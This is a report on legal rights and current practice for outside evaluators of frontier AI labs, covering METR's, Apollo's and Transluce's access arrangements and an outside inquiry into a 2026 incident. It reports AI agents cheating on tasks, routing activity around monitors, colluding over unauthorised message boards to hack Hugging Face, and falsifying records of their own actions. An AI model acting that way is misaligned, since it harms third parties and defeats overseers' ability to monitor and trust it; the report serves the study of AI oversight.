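# Legal rights for independent evaluators in the oversight of frontier AI

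## What would formal standing give an outside evaluator?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include models no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies, the labs, develop these models, and several let outsiders test them or examine how the company manages risk. Outsiders who see anything non-public usually do so by invitation, under a custom contract. The lab chooses the evaluator, has a large say over timing and scope, and does not have to invite the same evaluator back. Formal standing would give the evaluator rights that it could enforce and that the lab could not withdraw at will. If the evaluator had a right of access and the lab refused to let it in, the lab would be in breach of a duty, and the evaluator could go to a regulator or a court.

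Testing by invitation can work well. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers found safety problems that labs then fixed before release. It works less well when the lab and the evaluator disagree, especially about publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract terms that require outside assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, wrote of its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that "we didn't have any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the labs.

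### Evaluations, red teams and audits

An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is narrower and more demanding. Brundage and colleagues define it as a qualified party's systematic review of an organisation's records, technology and claims, done to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Giving a model a thousand biology questions and reporting the score is an evaluation, while checking whether the lab kept its published promise to hold back any model above a certain score is part of an audit. METR has asked people not to describe its work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to deploy.

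Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes much the same practice under the name adversarial testing, which it defines as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious actor might use. A red team can do a lot with a model and permission to attack it, but an auditor also needs documents, staff to question and a standard to check against, so the two need different kinds of access.

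Labs do most of this work themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The outsiders who might do it instead are a mixed group:

- Audit firms work for a fee, normally from the company under examination.
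- Non-profit evaluators such as METR live on donations or grants and specialise in frontier models.
- Academics test models as part of their research.
- Civil society groups tend to start from the people a system affects. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the EU's AI Act, counts audits by researchers and civil society as a vital part of any working audit system.
- Uninvited researchers test products that anyone can use. They have no contract with the lab, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk losing their access or facing legal threats.
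- Government institutes test models for the state. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate this work through a network that, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

Here, an independent evaluator is one outside both the lab and the government, so government institutes do not count.

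### Permissions, claims and duties

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld broke rights down into four elements, and two of them, privileges and claims, capture the difference between an invitation and a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that a person has a privilege, or permission, to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim that someone else do something if that person owes her a duty to do it. A neighbour who invites you in gives you permission to enter, which he can withdraw when he likes. An employer who signs a contract gives the employee a claim to her wages, so the employer cannot decide at the end of the month not to pay her.

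Hohfeld's other two elements are the power and the immunity. A power is the ability to change what someone may or must do, such as a ship captain's power to order a sailor to scrub the deck. An immunity protects its holder from such changes. A professor has an immunity if her university cannot fire her for publishing unpopular views.

An invited evaluator is mostly in the position of the neighbour's guest, although a contract does create some claims. If the lab has promised three weeks of access, the evaluator has a claim to three weeks. But the lab decided what to promise, and nothing obliges it to promise anything next time. Some agreements promise very little. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any of the four participating companies could leave silently partway through. Formal standing therefore requires both a claim and an immunity,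 with a source outside the lab's own contracts.

A law that requires labs to be audited does not necessarily give evaluators any rights. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a state law, signed in July 2026, that requires large labs to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits begin in 2028, with rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act constrains labs, but an evaluator can't insist on being the auditor or sue if a lab hires nobody. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, which expressly rules out private lawsuits.

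The effect of a duty to hire an auditor depends on who controls the audit. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. They concluded that an outside audit may work no differently from a company's audit of itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and is required to do little afterwards.

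### The rights one by one

A legislature could draw each right more widely or more narrowly. The table gives one plausible version of each.

| Right | Who would hold it | What the lab would owe | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Accredited evaluators | Use of the model and, where the test needs them, its internals, records and staff | A regulator, through orders and fines |
| Disclosure | Accredited evaluators under a duty of secrecy | Specified non-public facts, or reasons for a refusal | A regulator, or an arbiter who can inspect the disputed material |
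| Publication | Any evaluator who has finished an examination | No veto over findings, and redaction only on listed grounds | A court, by refusing to uphold a gag clause |
| Protection from retaliation | Anyone who tests in good faith, with or without an invitation | No lawsuit, account ban or loss of access because of the research | A court, through damages or reinstatement |
| Referral | Any evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | No penalty for taking a finding to the authorities | A court or the regulator |
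| Objection | Evaluators with a recognised role before release | An answer, a wait or a halt, depending on the strength of the right | A regulator or a court |

People ask for access more often than any other right. Commenters in a US government consultation on AI accountability named lack of access to system components, including documentation, data, code and the models themselves, as one of the main barriers, according to NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024). A right only to use the model might still be worth little, because a lab could satisfy a carelessly drafted one with a login and a hundred queries. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats model access as one part of an auditor's authority, alongside the number of queries the auditor can make and the computing power available for analysis.

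A disclosure entitlement would require the lab to hand over things like incident logs and its own test results, so an evaluator with access would not have to guess where to look for faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a lab get whatever further information they request, unless the lab has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason. It also proposes that the evaluator keep editorial control over what is published, while the lab has a narrow right to redact sensitive material. These are proposed as terms for a lab and an evaluator to agree in advance, so a lab can decline them, whereas a law could make them rights that don't depend on the lab's agreement.

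Uninvited researchers can face open retaliation. Raji and colleagues cite the cease-and-desist letter that New York University researchers received while studying how Facebook delivers adverts. An invited evaluator is more likely to be punished by not being invited back, and a court would probably struggle to tell that apart from an ordinary business decision. METR acknowledged in its 2026 report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. Much of the protection that invited evaluators need may therefore have to come from the access right, because a lab cannot retaliate by withholding access it is legally required to give.

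A referral right covers findings that an evaluator should not publish but that someone in authority ought to know, such as a working method for getting round a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues list four arrangements for serious concerns: no formal procedure, a senior safety employee, an independent oversight body such as the company's board, and a government body. Only the government body is outside the company, and a referral right would let an evaluator go there without the lab's consent. Whistleblower laws do not necessarily help an outside evaluator, since the Illinois provisions that Davis Wright Tremaine describes cover employees.

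### Degrees of objection

An objection right is a power in Hohfeld's sense, since its holder can change what the lab must do next. It can be very weak or very strong:

1. A comment. The evaluator tells the lab before release what it thinks is wrong. The lab may ignore it.
2. A comment that the lab must answer. The lab has to give written reasons, and those reasons stay on record if something later goes wrong.
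3. A petition to a regulator. The evaluator asks a public body to step in. That body decides whether to do anything, and the release can go ahead in the meantime.
4. A temporary delay. The objection itself stops the release for a fixed period, unless a regulator or court lifts the stop early.
5. A veto. The lab cannot release the model until the evaluator agrees.

This ranking is by formal force, and the order could differ in practice. A petition to a regulator with no staff may achieve less than a comment that the lab must answer in public. The largest step is from petitioning to delaying a release, because the release then depends on the evaluator's judgment, whereas a mistaken comment or petition only creates some paperwork for the lab.

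### Who counts as serving the public?

Advocates of these rights usually want them for public-interest evaluators, meaning independent evaluators whose stated duty is to the public and not to a paying client. People disagree about what should make such a statement believable.

A stated mission is the easiest test to meet. METR describes its mission as finding and publishing evidence about AI risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and there is no reason to doubt it, but any consultancy could adopt a similar sentence. Independent funding is harder to fake. METR is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier labs. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies, so even a strict funding rule can leave some dependence in place. A statute could instead impose a legal duty by making loyalty to the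 public a condition of accreditation, and an evaluator that softened its findings for a lab would lose its licence. A commercial audit firm could meet that condition while taking the lab's fee, although it would fail any test based on funding.

It also matters which public an evaluator represents. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally attend to the police who buy it, while the people living under it may want something else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) addresses whom evaluations should serve before it discusses access or money, which seems the right order. Two unelected groups, one worried about catastrophic misuse and the other about discrimination, could both speak sincerely for the public and disagree about whether a model is fit for release. This hardly matters if they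 can only comment, since both can do so, but it matters a great deal if one of them holds a veto.

### One release, with and without rights

Take an invented case. A lab plans to release a model in ten days. The model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself, and the lab's safety report will state that a monitoring system catches the agent whenever it strays from its task. A non-profit evaluator, testing a near-final version, finds that the agent can relabel its own activity so that the monitor never sees it. (The fault is realistic: Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's internal monitoring, where changing one setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitor.)

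If the evaluator works by invitation, it reports the fault to the lab. The engineers may well be grateful, fix the fault and release a few days late. But suppose a manager replies that the final version has solved the problem. The evaluator cannot check, because its contract covers only the earlier version. It asks to publish, and the lab agrees a month after release but cuts the paragraph on monitoring. By then, customers have already relied on the safety report.

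If the evaluator gains rights one at a time, a right of access lets it test the final version and learn that the fix fails, but it still cannot tell anyone outside the lab. A disclosure entitlement lets it obtain the lab's internal test records and learn that staff found the same fault six weeks earlier and rated it minor. The evaluator can then make a stronger case to the manager, but only in private.

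A right to publish lets the evaluator warn customers about the version it tested, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The evaluator cannot say whether the final version is any safer, because it has not seen that version. Protection from retaliation might let the evaluator write more bluntly in the ten days before release, but otherwise it helps only later, if the lab closes the evaluator's account and a court orders it reopened. A right of referral lets the evaluator send a regulator everything it has, including details too dangerous to publish. The outcome depends on whether the regulator has someone who can understand the file, and the authority to act on it, within ten days.

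A right to object applies to the release itself, and its effect depends on its form. If the evaluator can only comment, it has roughly what it already had by invitation. If the lab must answer, the manager has to state in writing that the fault is fixed, which is uncomfortable when test records could contradict the statement. A petition puts the dispute before the regulator while the countdown to release continues. A thirty-day delay stops the countdown and gives the engineers time for a proper repair. A veto stops it until the evaluator is satisfied.

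The evaluator might be wrong. Perhaps the relabelling worked only because the test version lacked a second monitor that the released product will have. In that case, the lab has lost an hour to the comment, a day or so to the written answer, or a month to the delay. If the evaluator has a veto, the model stays unreleased until the evaluator admits the mistake or someone with authority over the evaluator overrules it.

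## How do outside evaluators get into AI labs now?

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on terms much like those of the invited evaluator in the invented case. OpenAI supplied the model before release, METR took no fee, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary before it could be published. Tests like this go back to GPT-4 in 2023. Since 2025, labs have also let outsiders review their risk reports, study four companies in a single exercise and, from late 2026, work on the premises. The labs entered all these arrangements voluntarily, and the terms vary considerably.

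### Testing a model before release

OpenAI gave METR access through a programming interface to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire from another METR exercise.

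METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated too often for the measurement to work. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tests can reliably measure. METR trusted neither number. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

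OpenAI's power to approve the summary gave it the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, but this power seems to have mattered less in practice. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also defended the arrangement, arguing that labs can share more technical detail if they know it won't be passed on, and that both sides can try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR had accepted the same approval rule in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

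METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, which METR could evaluate without permission because anyone can download their weights. Donors, not labs, pay for this work, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. A lab that wanted to pressure METR would therefore have to use its control over access to its models.

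The lab also chooses what gets tested. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-horizon autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. The outside teams used their own methods in each area.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which specialises in scheming, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a lab uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that these risks depend on the lab's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. It cites the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the platform Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than any final test would have taken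 place. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument about timing still holds, because a test shortly before release is too late to catch problems when they arise earlier in development.

### Reviewing a lab's own risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that some danger from its models is low, and it has had METR review several of them. The first was about sabotage, meaning harmful autonomous action by the models themselves. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. Anthropic still decided what to redact from a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, but METR (2026) again saw the full text and judged the redactions against four criteria.

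The most critical of these reviews came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

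Anthropic cooperated with METR's review, answering more than two dozen questions and sharing a draft of its own internal review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. It published verdicts on both the original and the anticipated revision, and recommended that people read the verdict on the original. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, in October and November 2026. So an invited evaluator can publish an unflattering finding and still get more work, at least at Anthropic.

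A review also has limits. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 when METR published, so the finding could embarrass the company or improve the next report but could not affect the release. A reviewer also starts from the lab's argument. METR pointed out that the survey was weak, but Anthropic had chosen the survey. METR has since gone further and published its own assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

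### Four labs in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed companies rather than single models. METR designed the process, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March.

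Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included only the non-public facts the companies approved. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

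No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only small changes in response. This was a meaningful improvement on earlier deals, as METR said, because an evaluator that needs approval has to negotiate over its conclusions. Here the companies could dispute only the underlying facts.

The companies could still remove a lot. METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that companies took out "interesting pieces of color" that it did not flag. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A careful researcher might drop such claims anyway. But the report was not designed to show which of the four labs had the weakest monitoring, which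 a customer or a legislator would like to know.

METR staff have also spent a few weeks at a time inside labs looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the labs' own AI agents.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, amid public alarm about AI safety, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Elon Musk, also expressed support for embedding evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for an extended period, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or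 resources, or if labs ignored their findings.

The phrase "employee-level" is ambiguous, because a new recruit in marketing and an engineer who can read every training log are both employees. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than a hundred signatories tried to define it more precisely. They asked for the access that a lab's own senior staff have when they do comparable risk assessments, with an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who run evaluation organisations. One of these was the head of Transluce, the non-profit that, according to Transluce's *Governance*, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Some signatories therefore hoped to work under these conditions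 themselves. That gives them a motive to ask for generous terms, but they also know from experience what holds up an evaluation.

OpenAI published its own terms four days after the letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports four areas for testing and seven principles, including time for the company to fix what assessors find before they publish. Then, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced on 16 November that it had chosen four organisations:

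- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models try to subvert their developers' control. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results). OpenAI fixed the scope, and METR sets its own priorities within it.
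- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal tests of whether its models are aligned.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and that assessment seems fair. The other three are closer to what the letter's signatories had in mind.

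Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Each Transluce staff member who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, along with selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

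The table sets the letter's conditions beside the pledges, as The News International reported them, and beside the terms that OpenAI's evaluators later got.

| Condition in the letter | Amodei's and Altman's pledges | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access like that of senior staff who assess the same risks, including candid private talks with employees | Employee-level access | Selected models, tests and records; Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's |
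| Freedom to publish, with only time-limited redactions on listed grounds | Not specified | Evaluators write their own reports; OpenAI can ask for redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Not specified | Transluce can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get its unredacted findings |
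| No retaliation, and funding that survives an unwelcome finding | Not specified | No protection among the terms that Transluce published; it takes no fee that OpenAI could stop |
| Several evaluators per lab, with different expertise | Evaluators in the plural, no number | Four organisations |
| No ownership by a lab, no other significant business with it, no pay that depends on findings | Not specified | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI approves its individual staff |

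OpenAI did best on the number of evaluators and on the line to the board, neither of which was part of Altman's reported pledge. It fell short on access, which he had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complain that the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but is glad that it exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. He adds that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies had made to the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The judgment could change in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment using broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

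Under its publication terms, Apollo cannot report what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce likewise plans to list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They don't give the evaluator more evidence, but they let it tell readers about a refusal, which the earlier arrangements mostly did not.

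### What the labs want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report lists three functions for outside assessment:

- **Confirmation** checks the lab's own work. An outsider might rerun the lab's tests, ask whether they measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from results to conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong here.
- **Robustness** means examining a safety claim with methods the lab did not use, as METR does when it measures time horizons.
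- **Supplementation** adds expertise or extra hands that the lab lacks. Goodfire's work on training looks like a case of it.

Informing the public is METR's whole purpose, but it is not one of these three purposes. That difference explains much about the terms of access. If outside testing exists to improve the lab's decisions, a private report is enough and publication is optional. It also makes sense for the lab to decide when outsiders test and how deeply, as the Frontier Model Forum says its members do. The report says outside assessment complements internal safety work and does not replace it.

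Outside evaluators have sensible reasons not to repeat every test a lab runs. The lab's own staff know the system best. Repeating the tests takes time and computing power, and may require the lab to share secrets that it cannot share securely. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a light check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, with deeper testing for models close to one.

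But the lab normally measures how far away the threshold is. If its biology test is faulty and makes a dangerous model look harmless, the lab will order the light check for a model that needed the deep one. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that replication often turns up subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the lab ran the original test. A lab acting in good faith could make this mistake, which is a better argument for letting someone else set the depth of testing than any suspicion about motives.

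### What a lab can still withdraw

A lab can withdraw an evaluator's next invitation more easily than anything else. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this point against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He imagines an evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will end his chances of a job at the lab and of later evaluations, and he argues that the standard cannot remove that pressure. METR's critical review of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can resist it, but one published review can't show which criticisms other evaluators decided not to make, and METR itself admits to softening its approach for the sake of its relationships.

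A lab can also narrow an evaluation already under way. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access or ask Transluce to cut parts of its report. Labs could also withdraw the free model use that METR relies on for research and evaluations. The September pledges are weaker still, because Amodei and Altman made them in posts on X, which give evaluators no rights. OpenAI's first pilots already offer less than Altman described.

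Some things are harder for labs to take back. OpenAI could not have stopped METR from publishing the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that rested only on public information. Evaluators also keep the skills they have gained. Under the November terms, a lab that refuses access can expect the final report to disclose the refusal, which gives it a reason not to refuse.

A company could silently leave the Frontier Risk Report without any such consequence until it approved the use of its non-public information. If one of the four companies had disliked its private report enough to leave, the public report would have covered only three.

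## What did the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

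OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment. The assessment was a hard test of access by invitation because OpenAI had an embarrassing event to explain and held nearly all the evidence.

### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine researchers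 in some depth.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was reasonable because perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. But the terms excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training might explain a good deal of the behaviour, but the team could not investigate it.

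OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The company has said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope. Some agents were also trying to erase past entries from the records of their own actions. The team saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but under the terms it could not investigate whether any succeeded later.

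The inquiry also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were, so it covered the agents' conduct but very little of OpenAI's.

### What OpenAI could remove

The team had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

According to a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text. The inquiry team and OpenAI negotiated wording to describe the important redactions. If they had failed to agree on how to describe one, the statement would have had to disclose that something important was missing. This is useful because readers can usually see where the gaps are. But the team decides what counts as important, and the statement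 can only cover material the team saw, so it offers no assurance about a file that OpenAI never handed over.

Some of the noted redactions were substantial. OpenAI removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited the report to thirty raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, although the team's private report to the company had more than a hundred. The team paraphrased the rest and marked places where it was unsure what the original meant. The paraphrasing weakens the study because the agents' exact words are much of the evidence for how they reasoned.

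OpenAI's feedback went beyond confidential material, and the team changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage labs from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

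There is no reason to doubt them, and they deserve credit for the disclosure. Their concern was also partly for the public, since a report that scared labs away from outside inquiries could leave the public knowing less about the next incident. Still, as with the Frontier Risk Report, readers can't tell which passages the concern affected.

### Which models the team could run

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, a "highly-persistent internal model" that it did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The team could run Sol and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, but not HPIM, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not run either.

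Because the team could not run HPIM, it could only study what the model had already done. Running the model would have let the team put it back in a similar situation and change one thing at a time, for example by giving it only solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat. OpenAI may have had a good safety reason for locking HPIM away.

The team used Sol mainly to analyse the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had to defer substantially to Sol's analysis. Sol made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It had also taken part in the attack. The team noticed no specific case of Sol lying about the evidence, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

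Even with this help, the team ran out of time. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team ran twelve searches across the final set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, but had no time to absorb much of the output from three of those searches.

### How two days became six

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200 others. The full message-board data arrived late on the final day. In its draft, the team warned that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data was.

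OpenAI invited the team back for 5 and 6 August. Just before that visit, the team proposed a broader set of data that would show whether it had seen all the relevant activity. The team was also willing to continue with the data it had, as long as it could describe the limitations. OpenAI chose that option, saying the broader set would take much longer to assemble.

During the August visit, the team took 100 random messages from the board and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. The transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. It then used a simple keyword search to gather about 1,200 transcripts and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. This time, the team matched 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in its data.

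The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on its last visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions. It found at least 96 transcripts with false entries, all of them small tests as far as it could tell. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. If the inquiry had stopped after the planned two days, the public report would have covered less than a third of the activity and would not have mentioned that agents had tampered with the evidence.

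The team discovered the gap only because OpenAI had given it both the message board and the transcripts, which it could compare. With only the selected transcripts, it would have had no good way to estimate what was missing.

### Was it independent?

Critics thought the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. They objected to the missing model and to the use of Sol to investigate an attack that Sol had taken part in. The most serious complaint was that OpenAI could redact the report, end the arrangement or decline to invite anyone after the next incident, and still take public credit for an independent investigation. Some argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that the behaviour had begun before the period METR was studying.

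METR's defence is in its report, which came out before these criticisms. Wijk and colleagues point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming during an unusually busy period, and call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

The history of the three visits supports METR's view that OpenAI acted in good faith. A company determined to hide the facts would be unlikely to have repeated an analysis that exposed gaps in its own data, and then to have filled most of those gaps. But the critics are also right to be concerned about OpenAI's control over the inquiry. OpenAI decided each time whether to extend it, and the extensions brought more data and more days but still did not cover the excluded subjects or the missing model.

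METR was probably right not to withdraw in protest. OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement, so a public exit would have embarrassed the company, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account. An evaluator with a right to the missing evidence could have insisted on it without threatening to leave.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, its proposal for what such an inquiry needs. A model's propensities are what it tends to do when it has the choice, rather than what it is able to do.

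METR wants labs to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Its Frontier Risk Report documented 44 such incidents. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. According to The Decoder's summary, they would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the lab's planned fixes would address it.

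Investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

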